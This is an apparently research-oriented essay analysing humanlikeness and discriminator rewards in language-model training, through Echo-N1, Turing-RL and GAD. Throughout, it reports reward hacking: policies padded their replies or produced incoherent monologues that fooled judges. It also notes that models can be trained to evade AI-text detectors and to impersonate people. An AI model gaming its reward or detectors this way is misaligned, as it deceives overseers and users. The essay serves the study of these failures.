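Askell and colleagues explain why ranking by the discriminator alone is a mistake. Suppose people end a certain sentence with the right word 40% of the time and the language model does so 50% of the time. A perfect discriminator scores the right word 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 0.44. If people use a wrong word 0.2% of the time and the model uses it 0.1% of the time, that word scores 0.67 and ranks first, although it is almost never correct.

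The remedy is to multiply the model's probability by D/(1 − D), a correction that Deng and colleagues had used on whole passages. The right word then gets 50% × 0.8 = 40%, and the wrong word gets 0.1% × 2 = 0.2%, which are the human probabilities. This combined score did improve on the language model.

Askell and colleagues also tested whether human-versus-machine pairs could prepare a model for learning preferences. Human preference data are expensive, so they first trained preference models on a large set of text pairs built from Reddit. In one version, people had written both texts, while in the other, a language model's text replaced the worse one.

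The pairs with machine text helped much more on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, and somewhat more on predicting which summaries people preferred. Results were mixed on five tests of ethical judgement. Askell and colleagues think this is probably because all the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries were machine-written, while the ethics tests contained no machine text.

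In 2021, machine authorship was a fairly good sign that a text was worse than a human-written one. Pairs that label the human text as better would probably teach a preference model much less today, and where people prefer the assistant's answer, they would train the model to favor the answer people like less.

### What readers choose

People's choices are more direct evidence of their preferences than reward models' scores, which are only estimates. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measured how humanlike a text's tone is by using GPT-2 to compare the text's probability after "He said" or "She said" with its probability after "It said". On matched prompts, people's answers had a more humanlike tone than language models' answers. But in five preference datasets, the preferred answers had a less humanlike tone than the rejected ones. This gap between preferred and rejected answers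 was small, at most about 4% in any dataset, and it reversed for greetings.

Text can have a humanlike tone and still be easy to identify as machine-written. "Happy to help!" sounds like a person speaking, so it scores high on tone, but a detector might well recognise it as a typical assistant phrase. In a follow-up study, Cheng and colleagues trained a Llama model to use a less humanlike tone. Annotators preferred its answers for 40% of prompts and the original model's for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants disliked phrases like "Happy to help!" because they added words without information.

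The best case for a humanlikeness reward is that where assistant text is padded or formulaic, making it more human could also make it better. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) provide good evidence for this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They asked writers with graduate training in fiction and three leading assistants to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works. Readers compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which.

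The table gives the approximate chance that a reader chose the machine's passage, first for style and then for quality. The figures for prompted assistants are converted from the published odds ratios.

| | Prompted assistants | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 trained writers | 29% / 27% | 74% / 58% |
| 516 general readers | 51% / 57% | 80% / 70% |
| Share flagged as AI by Pangram | 97% | 3% |

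The trained writers strongly preferred the human passages to ordinary assistant text, and they liked prompted passages less when the detector scores were higher. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect. General readers' preferences were much less related to the detector's score, and they slightly preferred the assistants' writing for quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's passages, and Pangram rarely flagged them.

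Fine-tuning made ChatGPT's literary prose both harder to detect and more popular. However, it also taught ChatGPT the style of the author it was imitating, so the study can't show that lower detectability caused the preference. ChatGPT also learned from books by acclaimed authors, and no detector served as a reward. Training against a detector on average web text might remove the clichés without improving the prose.

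The disagreement between the two groups of readers fits a wider pattern. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) analyses 1,471 stories and the judgements of 101 readers, and finds that most non-experts valued readability and rich wording, while most experts cared more about themes, rhetorical variety and emotional development. A preference reward model learns the preferences of the people who label its data. A model trained on general readers' labels may therefore reward clichés that a detector would penalise, while one trained on novelists' labels might largely agree with the detector on fiction.

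Many developers now use an LLM judge instead of human readers, which could widen the gap. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and machine stories about equally on most qualities, with small advantages for the machine stories on authenticity and elaboration. An LLM judge given the same unlabelled stories strongly favoured the machine ones and gave all of them a perfect score for originality. A policy that already writes this way could not earn a higher originality score from such a judge, even if readers found its stories stale.

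## Echo-N1: a humanlikeness judge for a companion chatbot

The Chinese start-up NatureSelect first tried using an LLM judge to train its chatbot to write like a human. Such a judge is an obvious starting point because it needs only a prompt, though one that favours machine-written stories seems poorly suited to the task. NatureSelect makes EVE, a companion app with 3D virtual partners, according to Youxi Chaguan's *The company behind the first 3D AI boyfriend secures another round*.

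Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, describe the company's 32-billion-parameter model for small talk and emotional support. They started from Qwen3-32B, an open model, and put it through SFT and then reinforcement learning. The reward in the second stage is a sum:

total reward = empathy reward + humanlikeness reward.

### A yes-or-no reward

The humanlikeness reward is 1 if a judge classifies the reply as written by a person and 0 if it classifies it as written by a machine. The judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving the verdict.

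A yes-or-no verdict carries less information than a probability. In the earlier example, a perfect judge would give 1 to jokes and vague answers, because people write both more often than the starting policy does, and 0 to full answers. If the judge is frozen, the reward stops pushing the policy to change once it no longer writes full answers, whatever mix of jokes and vague answers is left.

Zhang and colleagues prefer such rewards because they find them harder to exploit. Their evidence comes from experiments on empathy with WorldPM, a reward model with 72 billion parameters. Under its ordinary score, the policy learned to write longer and longer replies until it hit the length limit. Using a yes-or-no version of the reward delayed this problem but didn't prevent it, and the same was true of scoring each reply against a reference answer. The reference comparison moved the start of the problem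 from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000.

### The prompted judge and the text that fooled it

The team's first humanlikeness judge was a leading general-purpose model prompted to consider coherence, emotion, social tone, style and intention. The prompt listed fragmented phrasing and exaggerated feeling as possible signs of AI. During training, the reward kept rising while the policy's outputs became stranger.

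The paper's appendix includes a translation of one of these outputs, a monologue that begins "Secular morality? Secular morality? I don't understand any of that." It tells the listener in a long run of short clauses that they are free, loved, brave and fearless, dismisses morality as a shackle, and ends "you, my hero, you, my light, you, you, you".

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged this text human, with a confidence of 95 out of 100. The prompt had listed repetition and fragments as warning signs, and Gemini noted both in its explanation but attributed them to a person overcome by emotion. It also counted the broken ending as proof of authenticity. Writing out the reasoning didn't help here, because the same flaw can support either verdict.

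Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) had much the same problem with a different reward in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write the next line of an everyday conversation. A prompted judge scored how close the line was in meaning to the real one and whether it contained the same information. The reward rose throughout training, but when two annotators compared 100 of the trained model's lines with the real ones, the model won none of the comparisons. It had won 36.5% before this training, and a version trained with ordinary SFT on the real lines won 47.25%.

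The policy had learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier lines word for word, ask needless questions and offer several possible replies in brackets. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks but led to others. Letting the policy reason before it replied made things worse. The reward reached about 1.8 out of 2, compared with 1.4 without reasoning, while the average log-probability of the real lines fell to −10.2, compared with −4.4. (It was −3.6 before training.)

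Gandhi and colleagues found that the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, but they didn't train against it. A stronger judge may only have different weaknesses. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, for instance, 125 of 128 scientific abstracts ended up on the same theme when the judge was a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Training a judge on conversations

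Zhang and colleagues concluded that they had to train their own judge. The human examples came from pairs of annotators who chatted with each other over four or five days. For the machine examples, language models played both the companion and the user. The training data for the judge had three parts:

- Single utterances, labelled by whether a person or a model wrote them.
- Replies in context. The researchers took a human conversation and replaced the last reply with one from a language model.
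- Replies with the wrong context. They swapped the last user message between two conversations and left the replies where they were.

A judge trained only on single utterances can learn what human phrasing looks like, but it can't tell whether a reply makes sense in context. Suppose a user writes "My cat died this morning" and a person replies "oh no, how old was she?" This judge would find the reply just as human if the user had written "I got the job!" A policy trained on such a judge can therefore earn the full reward with casual phrases unrelated to the conversation. Echo-N1 reports this failure in practice, with replies that were humanlike in style but inconsistent in meaning.

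The second kind of data includes the conversation, but the judge may not need it. A language model's condolences probably differ in style from a person's, so the judge could get the label right from the reply alone.

Swapping the user messages removes this shortcut. The same human reply now appears once after the message about the cat and once after the message about the job. Cho and colleagues used mismatched pairs in the same way to teach coherence. The swap only makes sense as training if the mismatched conversations are labeled machine-made, even when a person wrote every word. The judge then estimates whether a person would say this at this point in the conversation, rather than purely detecting authorship, which is closer to what a companion app needs.

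Before SFT, staff corrected typing errors and removed verbal tics from the human conversations, and reworded robotic phrases in the machine ones. The judge's data came from the same collection. If it used the edited versions, it lacked some of the easiest clues for telling human from machine text.

### A more accurate judge that worked worse

The researchers trained two versions of the judge. The context-free version receives only the reply, while the context-aware version also receives the conversation so far. They tested both, along with several prompted models, on ordinary examples and on a set of outputs that had fooled the first judge. The table shows their accuracy.

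| Judge | Ordinary test set | Outputs that fooled the first judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Trained judge, context-free | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, context-aware | 89.5% | 31.3% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the prompted models' poor results to their training, which aims at helpfulness and harmlessness rather than recognising human speech. This is plausible, but the comparison is also quite unfair to these models. Unlike the prompted models, the trained judges had learned from the same kind of data as the ordinary test set. Every text in the last column was included because it fooled a prompted model, which partly explains why similar models score low there.

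Of the two trained judges, the researchers found only the context-aware one usable for training. In the table, the context-free judge is slightly better on ordinary examples and nearly three times as accurate on the hacked outputs. But when they used it as a reward, the policy exploited it severely, producing replies with natural phrasing and poor logic.

The hacked outputs came from a policy trained against a different judge. The context-free judge caught them, which shows that it didn't share the other judge's weaknesses. But training a policy against the context-free judge favors outputs that exploit its own weaknesses. It ignored the conversation, and a test on isolated texts can't reveal that weakness.

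The empathy experiments in Echo-N1 follow the same pattern. WorldPM picked the better of two replies 98.0% of the time on familiar data, while Echo-N1's own reasoning judge scored 93.3% under a stricter rule that required the right answer with the replies shown in both orders. The policy exploited WorldPM, not the reasoning judge, by writing long replies.

Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the context-aware judge classified more than two thirds of the hacked outputs as human. It may have learned to weigh whether a reply fits the context and become more tolerant of odd style. Either way, the policy could have exploited this weakness. The final training run may have avoided it because it had a different starting point, because it was too short, or because the empathy reward offset any gain in reward from such monologues. A run with the humanlikeness reward alone would help to decide between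 these explanations, but they don't report one. They also describe the context-free judge's failure only in words, without reward curves or human ratings.

### What changed in the trained model

Three of the tests in the next table are public. NatureSelect built the fourth, which checks whether the model remembers facts and keeps track of time and of who is who after 15 rounds of conversation.

| Test | Qwen3-32B | After SFT | Echo-N1 |
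| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.0 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Factual questions in Chinese (ChineseSimpleQA) | 44.0 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Humanlikeness in role-play (CharacterEval) | 2.85 | 3.08 | 3.12 |
| Conversational reasoning (NatureSelect) | 45.5 | 29.1 | 34.6 |

The model mostly kept its general abilities, except for conversational reasoning. Its scores on that test are consistent with a set of 55 questions, which would mean it answered 25 correctly at the start, 16 after SFT and 19 after reinforcement learning.

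Nearly all of the gain in humanlikeness came from SFT. The stage that used the humanlikeness judge added only 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general assistant, scored 3.23, still higher than Echo-N1.

The large gains were in empathy, on tests that NatureSelect built. In one, a judge compared two models' replies to an emotional message at the end of a fixed conversation. Echo-N1 beat the original Qwen3-32B 79.9% of the time. In another, language models played 30 troubled users over conversations of 12 to 45 turns. Qwen3-32B succeeded with none. Echo-N1 succeeded with 14 according to the paper's text, but 17 according to its list of individual cases. Three larger general-purpose models succeeded with 27 to 29.

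Echo-N1 used Gemini 2.5 Pro in almost every step. Gemini generated the graded replies used to train the empathy judge, wrote the reference answers that the policy had to beat, and was the main judge in both empathy tests. Some of the measured improvement may therefore be closer agreement with Gemini's empathy judgments.

The 30 conversations are also the most direct measure of how human the finished model sounds. Four prompted models rated the naturalness of its language at 21.7 out of 30, up from 13.7 for Qwen3-32B. But one of the four was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others were general-purpose models of the kind the paper found unreliable for judging humanlike text. No people rated the outputs, so it is unclear whether users would find Echo-N1 more human than the model it started from.

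### Why the product needed an empathy reward

The paper's example of the empathy judge shows what a humanlikeness reward doesn't measure. A student preparing for an entrance exam says that all the memorising is making them break down. One reply sympathises and asks whether they are still memorising. The other calls it torture and offers to find some music to clear their head. A person could easily have written either reply, and both fit the conversation, so a good humanlikeness judge should give both a 1. The empathy judge first infers what the user needs from the conversation, then prefers the second reply because the first leads the student straight back to the task.

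Zhang and colleagues also want a companion that is often more empathetic than people are. A humanlikeness reward can't encourage this. If people rarely respond to distress with much patience or insight, the reward penalises very patient or insightful replies, just as it penalised full answers in the earlier example.

The SFT results point the same way. SFT raised the humanlikeness score, but the resulting model won only 35.2% of its empathy comparisons with the original. This isn't a clean test, because most of the SFT dialogue was role-play and only 4.45% of the data was high-quality companion conversation. The researchers blame this mix for the decline.

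Adding the two rewards solves only part of the problem. In a plain sum, a humanlike but cold reply earns 1, the same as a kind but robotic one. The paper says elsewhere that small talk gets only the humanlikeness reward. If so, the reward for small talk doesn't measure whether a reply is useful to the user, beyond how well it fits the conversation.

Some humanlike phrases may put users off. In the user study by Cheng and colleagues, people objected to lines such as "I can imagine that feeling" as misleading, because a language model can't do what they describe. People often say such things to each other, so a humanlikeness judge probably won't penalise them, and an empathy judge may well reward them.

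A companion chatbot can also be convincing and comforting in ways that are bad for the user. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that China introduced rules in July 2026 against emotional dependency on such products. The rules require a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use and an intervention when a user shows signs of dependency. Both of Echo-N1's rewards score one reply at a time, so neither can measure how long a lonely user has been talking to the app.

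## Turing-RL: rewarding a simulated user for passing as a real one

Developers use models that play the user, called user simulators, to test and train assistants when conversations with real people would be too slow or expensive. Sounding human is much closer to sufficient for a simulator than for a companion chatbot, which also has to be good for its user. Real users are vague, change their minds and ignore questions, so a simulator that is clearer and more patient than they are gives misleading results.

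In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of a set of customer-service tasks with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% when leading AI assistants played the user. A developer who relied on those simulated users would overestimate the agent's completion rate by about 20 points.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes humanlikeness the training goal. Turing-RL trains Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write a particular person's next message. The model receives a few of that person's earlier conversations and a short persona that another language model wrote from them. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on real messages and continues with GRPO, using a very small KL weight (0.001).

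### A reward capped at five

The judge is a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, used with a prompt but without special training. It reads the person's history, the current conversation, and two unlabeled replies, the real one and the policy's. After conversion to a fixed order, its rating runs from 1 (the real reply is definitely the human one) to 7 (the policy's reply definitely is), and 4 means the judge can't distinguish them.

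Following its prompt, the judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 on whether it responds to something in the conversation, whether its goal is plausible for this person and whether its style matches theirs. The judge then subtracts penalties for faults such as copying old messages or sounding like an assistant. The gap between the replies' totals sets the rating.

In one training example, a user asked where rain comes from, and the assistant answered and offered to explain the water cycle. The real user then wrote "is it safe to drink the rain", while the policy produced "What is the water cycle?" The judge scored the real reply 2.8 and the policy's 2.0, almost entirely because this user types in lower case and often leaves out question marks. That gap gives a rating of 3. If the policy had typed the same question in the user's style, raising its style score from 0.3 to 0.9, the rating would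 have been 4.

The reward is

(min(rating, 5) − 1) / 6,

so a rating of 3 earns 0.33, a 4 earns 0.50, and a 5, 6 or 7 earns 0.67. Wang and colleagues added the cap because in early experiments the judge rated some of the policy's replies as much more human than the human's. They treated this as reward hacking, since nothing can resemble a person more than that person does.

The cap limits the problem, but the reward still favours being a little too typical over being accurate. If a policy wrote exactly as the user does, its replies would sometimes look more typical than the real ones and sometimes less. If half its ratings were 2 and half were 6, its average reward would be 0.42. A policy whose replies always looked slightly more typical than the real ones would consistently be rated 5, for an average reward of 0.67.

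Turing-RL separately penalizes replies whose length differs too much from the real one's. In chats, a reply between 0.6 and 1.4 times as long as the real one loses nothing, while one three times as long loses 0.23, more than it would lose if the judge scored it one point lower. The penalty makes sense because writing too much is one of the easiest ways to exploit a judge, as Echo-N1's policy did with WorldPM. But it also ties the policy to the length of one particular reply, when the same person might have written a much shorter or longer one.

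### Two rewards for matching the real reply

Wang and colleagues compared their reward with two others that score how well the policy reproduces what the user actually said.

The similarity reward comes from *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that copying a user's exact words is the wrong goal, because someone who dislikes a plan could write "bad idea" or "not a good start" and mean the same thing. In the version Wang and colleagues used, a judge lists one to three key points of the real reply, scores how well the policy's reply conveys each, averages the scores and subtracts a penalty for irrelevant or unsupported content.

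The log-probability reward comes from Gandhi and colleagues. The policy first writes its reasoning, and the reward is the average log-probability it then gives to the words of the real reply. In their own experiments, annotators preferred the trained model's reply to the real one 49.75% of the time, and this reward worked far better than the similarity reward that their policy exploited.

Wang and colleagues instead found that the log-probability reward did worse than the similarity reward. Differences in implementation could explain this. Gandhi and colleagues' similarity judge had only 3 billion parameters and scored coverage without an explicit penalty for extra content, which favored long replies. Gandhi and colleagues' full log-probability method also trains the policy directly on the real reply. Wang and colleagues dropped that part because training was more stable without it, so their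 reward depends only on the reasoning and not on the reply the policy then writes. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the full method.

The similarity baseline was also a reduced version of HumanLM that left out its main idea, which is to train the model to state the user's beliefs, emotions and stance as well. In Wu and colleagues' tests, adding this training raised average similarity from 10.3 to 13.2 out of 100.

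### What 360 people chose

Wang and colleagues tested the simulators on PRISM, a collection of chats between assistants and people from 75 countries, and on threads from two Reddit forums that they had kept out of training. They recruited 360 people to read a user's history and guess which of two replies that user had written. Each figure below is the share of 600 judgements in which people chose the model's reply over the real one.

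| Training | Chat | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing-RL | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Similarity reward | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| SFT only | 0.49 | 0.41 |

On chat, Turing-RL's lead was statistically significant over the similarity reward (p = 0.022) and SFT (p = 0.044). On Reddit, it significantly beat SFT (p = 0.0095) but not the similarity reward (p = 0.61). With a standard correction for four tests, only the Reddit result against SFT would remain significant.

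It's also odd to treat 0.57 as the best score in the table, because a perfect imitation would win half the time. The 95% confidence interval for Turing-RL on chat runs from 0.52 to 0.62, so people found its replies slightly more convincing than the real ones, which the cap was supposed to prevent.

One possible reason is that real users change the subject. In a chat example from the paper, the real user moves on to blaming technology companies, while every model stays close to the assistant's previous message. Turing-RL's chat replies also scored higher than the real ones on how specifically they fit the conversation and the user. Someone guessing which of two replies is real will often choose the one that follows more naturally. A simulator that never changed the subject could therefore win many of these comparisons and still be a poor sample of how users behave. The policy that always jokes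 has the same problem, and comparing one pair of replies at a time can't detect it.

A simulated user can also pass the test without predicting what the person said. In one tested configuration, Turing-RL's similarity to the real replies was 4.7% on chat and 3.3% on Reddit. The similarity reward did about as well, so the paper's claim that Turing-RL loses no similarity is correct, but both methods scored very low.

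Giving the policy only the persona, or only the history, barely changed its humanlikeness scores, so the judge may mostly reward sounding human rather than sounding like the particular user. Showing the judge the user's real reply next to a different person's reply would test this. Wu and colleagues came closer to testing individual accuracy by having 111 participants each reply to a Reddit post and then compare simulated replies with their own. Of these participants, 55.9% rated HumanLM's reply as mostly similar or nearly identical to theirs, against 45.0% for the best alternative.

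### A judge that notices more than people do

For automatic evaluation, Wang and colleagues used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared its accuracy at finding the real reply with that of a majority vote of about six people, using 50 users from each dataset. Sonnet did as well or better in most conditions. The two were about equally accurate on Turing-RL's chat replies, which were the hardest for both to tell from real ones.

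People had an average of about 1,300 words to read per question on chat and 1,700 on Reddit. They spent a median of only 34 to 39 seconds on the judgement page for chat and just over 50 for Reddit, though they had seen the history beforehand. Some of Sonnet's advantage may therefore come from people reading the text less thoroughly.

The simulator writes for an assistant, which is also a language model and may well respond to details that people miss. For example, an assistant could learn habits that work only on users who punctuate perfectly. This is a good reason to want a judge that is more observant than people. If the simulator wrote for human readers, training it on details that only a model notices would be mostly wasted effort.

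The judge's ratings also have to be accurate, and the evidence for that is mixed. Gandhi and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5's ratings with people's on 50 lines of dialogue. The correlations were only 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style, so they left both out of their reward, but Turing-RL's judge scores both. Sonnet's evaluation isn't a fully independent check either, because it uses the same criteria as the training reward. Sonnet favored Turing-RL over the similarity reward on both datasets, by a wide margin on chat, while people saw a modest advantage on chat and none on Reddit.

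The stronger evidence against prompted judges comes from *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026). Their simulator holds a whole conversation with an assistant to complete a given task, such as getting a piece of writing. They rewarded every version trained with reinforcement learning for conveying the task's requirements, but varied the reward for sounding natural. They tested each resulting simulator with three detectors, one of them newly trained on that simulator's output.

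| Reward for naturalness | Fools at least one detector | Average probability of being human, from the newly trained detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen discriminator | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Prompted judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| Prompted judge, choosing between real and simulated | 24.5% | 1.0% |
| None | 42.0% | 6.6% |
| Co-trained discriminator | 71.8% | 9.4% |
| SFT only, no reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 25.3% |

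Training with either prompted judge made the simulator less natural than training with no naturalness reward. One of these judges, which chose between a real and a simulated conversation, is fairly similar to Turing-RL's. Gul and colleagues got far better results with the co-trained discriminator, a small classifier they retrained every 25 steps. Even so, the simulator trained with this discriminator was easier for the newly trained detector to identify than the SFT model it started from.

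The two papers don't directly contradict each other. Turing-RL has a length penalty, a judge that sees the user's history, and a long list of rules against known tricks, any of which could have helped. The papers also measured different things. Wang and colleagues tested their simulators with people and a prompted judge, not with a classifier newly trained on the simulator's replies. Such a classifier might well find patterns in Turing-RL's replies that people miss.

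### Why leading assistants make poor users

GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B, prompted to play the user, scored little better on humanlikeness than the untrained Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' long, heavily hedged replies, which read like an assistant's. The judge's prompt accounts for part of the result, because it lists numbered steps, section headings, generic reassurance and phrases such as "You're absolutely right" as signs of a machine.

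Gul and colleagues did measure a real difference, though. Real users took a median of 34 words to convey each requirement of a task, while prompted assistants took between 77 and 190. Real users also revealed 56% of the task in their first message, compared with 70% to 77% for the two assistants shown. GPT-5.6-Sol, the most natural assistant they tested, fooled at least one detector in only 10.2% of conversations.

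Most of these habits are useful in an assistant. Someone who asks whether rainwater is safe to drink wants the relevant conditions and precautions, perhaps as a list. A discriminator that penalises lists and careful qualifications accurately reflects how users write, but using it to reward the assistant would make the answers worse.

### Hard to detect and useful for testing

Developers need an assistant to behave with simulated users as it would with real ones, and even for a simulator, passing as human is only a stand-in for that. Phan and colleagues measured both. In the table, detection is how often a judge correctly told simulated conversations from human ones. The error is the average gap, across tasks of different difficulty, between an agent's success rates with simulated and real users.

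| Simulator | Detection | Error in success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIMESIS-9B | 88.7% | 6.9 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.3% | 20.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 18.8 points |
| Osim-8B | 98.7% | 13.5 points |

MIMESIS, which Phan and colleagues trained on human conversations and on 13 awkward habits of real users, was the hardest simulator to detect and gave the best estimate of the agent's success. But Osim-8B, another purpose-built simulator, was as easy to detect as GPT-5.5 and gave a better estimate than GPT-5.5 did. Claude Opus 5 was harder to detect than either and gave the worst estimate. Detectability and estimate quality were measured on different sets of conversations, so the comparison is rough.

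Phan and colleagues also trained agents against frozen simulators. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 across nine unfamiliar simulated users, and those trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1. The test included no real people. Wang and colleagues leave the equivalent experiment with Turing-RL to future work, so it's unknown whether training against its more convincing simulated users would also produce better assistants.

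The Turing-RL paper warns about impersonation, a use that needs no further testing. A model that learns to pass as a specific person could write fraudulent messages in that person's name. The paper recommends watermarks and detectors as safeguards, although it is easy to train a model to evade detectors.

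## GAD: a frozen discriminator against one retrained during training

Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) trains a small language model, the student, to write like a larger one, the teacher. Ye, Dong and colleagues introduced it in November 2025 in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Its discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, so neither side of the comparison is human writing. They tested retraining directly by comparing a student trained against a frozen discriminator with one trained against a discriminator that kept learning alongside it. The test is relevant to human-versus-machine discriminators because a reward can go out of date in the same way whoever wrote the reference texts.

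The usual way to learn from a teacher is SFT on its answers. Some better methods also use the probabilities the teacher gives to each word, but the companies behind closed models such as GPT-5-Chat typically provide only text, which is enough to train a discriminator.

### How GAD trains the student

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer, which produces one score, D, at the end of an answer. For each prompt, it compares the teacher's answer with one of the student's, and its training minimises

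log(1 + exp(D(student's answer) − D(teacher's answer))).

The discriminator D is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss used for preference models, with the teacher's answer always labeled as preferred over the student's. The reward is D(student's answer). GRPO compares the rewards of eight answers to the same prompt, with a KL weight of only 0.001.

Both models need a warm-up of one pass over the data, during which the student trains on the teacher's answers with SFT and the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The two models then train adversarially for two passes, taking turns to update.

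### What the students gained

Ye and colleagues used about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, which contains real conversations with chatbots. To test a model, they had GPT-4o write its own answer to each prompt, then rate that answer and the model's from 1 to 10. The model's score is its rating divided by the sum of the two ratings, times 100, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7 and wrote 329 tokens on average.

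| Student | Before training | After SFT | After GAD | Tokens per answer after GAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 395 |

GAD beat SFT for every student. Human annotators also preferred GAD's answers in more than half of the pairs in almost every comparison, and the other model's in under 30%.

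The 14B student's 0.4-point lead over its teacher means much less. If GPT-4o's own answer gets an 8, 0.4 points on this scale is about 0.14 of a rating point. The untrained 14B model also scored only 1.7 points below GPT-5-Chat, so the test is probably too coarse to show how far apart those two models are.

Both warm-ups improved the 7B model's score. It scored 50.8 with both, 49.7 without SFT for the student, and 49.0 without the discriminator's warm-up, which is slightly below SFT alone. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop without student SFT to a discriminator that could separate the two models too easily. The 3B student scored lower with a 7B discriminator (47.8) than with one its own size (48.9).

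### Training against a frozen discriminator

For the frozen version, Ye and colleagues first ran the student's SFT pass. They then held the student fixed and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. Finally, they froze the discriminator and trained the student against it.

With a frozen discriminator, the student began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps by writing overlong answers, up to 1,300 tokens. The GAD paper reports that training with the co-trained discriminator stayed stable for thousands of steps, with no sign of reward hacking.

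The student answers used to train the frozen discriminator were about as long as the teacher's (the Qwen students averaged about 320 tokens after SFT), so the discriminator never learned to give a 1,300-token answer a low score. It may also have learned that slightly longer answers tend to be the teacher's, which a policy can exploit by writing much longer ones. A co-trained discriminator gets examples of overlong answers as soon as the student writes them.

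This is good evidence for retraining, since the frozen discriminator had two full passes of training and so probably wasn't a weak classifier. Gul and colleagues' results with user simulators also support retraining. But Ye and colleagues don't report how good the student's answers were before step 300, or whether a stronger KL penalty would have delayed the problem. A frozen discriminator with early stopping might have achieved part of GAD's gain.

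### Choosing checkpoints by length

After GAD training with the co-trained discriminator, the 14B student wrote a third more on the LMSYS test than the teacher did, and a third more than it had before training. A student that matched the teacher would also match its length, so the discriminator must have failed to penalize the extra text, or even rewarded it.

Ye and colleagues saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 50 steps. For each experiment, they reported the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answer lengths were "within an acceptable range", which they don't define. Length presumably drifted sometimes, since the rule would otherwise be unnecessary. The lengths in the table aren't evidence that GAD keeps length under control, because they chose the checkpoints partly by length.

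The rule also affects the students' scores, because the best of many checkpoints scores highest partly by luck. The teacher had no checkpoints to choose from, so the 14B student's 0.4-point lead means even less. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, so some of the students' gains may come from longer responses.

The comparison with the frozen discriminator is better supported because it tracks answer length throughout training. Retraining the discriminator prevented the runaway growth in length.

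*Distillation without the dark* describes a smaller replication by Baseten, a company that sells computing for AI models. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 20,000 answers from GPT-5.2. Answer length stayed stable over 2,400 adversarial steps, and GPT-4o rated the result above the warm-up model. They retrained only the discriminator's final layer, which suggests that fairly light retraining can be enough. However, they capped the length of the student's answers during warm-up so that it couldn't score well early on by padding them, and they didn't test how much either change mattered.

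### Old tricks that the discriminator forgets

A discriminator that trains only on the student's latest answers can lose what it learned from earlier ones. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student that moves from inventing facts to refusing to answer. The discriminator's new training data then contain refusals but few invented facts, so its scores for invented facts can drift upwards and the student can again raise its reward by inventing them.

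They therefore keep the last 4,096 comparisons, which cover about 16 training steps. Each contains a prompt, the teacher's answer and an old answer from the student. Half of the discriminator's training batch comes from this store, but the total number of comparisons doesn't change. The student still learns only from its new answers. According to Ma and colleagues, researchers had already used similar stores to stabilise adversarial image generation and imitation learning.

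The store changes a perfect discriminator's score from log(h/p) to log(h/q), where q is the mix of new and stored answers. In the earlier example of jokes and full answers, a policy overshot from 10% jokes to 75%, and a freshly trained discriminator then sent it to the opposite extreme. The table compares that discriminator's scores with those of one that draws half of its policy examples from the starting policy.

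| Answer | Reference, h | Policy, p | log(h/p) | Mix, q | log(h/q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joke | 50% | 75% | −0.41 | 43% | +0.16 |
| Vague | 40% | 24% | +0.51 | 22% | +0.59 |
| Full | 10% | 0.4% | +3.14 | 35% | −1.26 |

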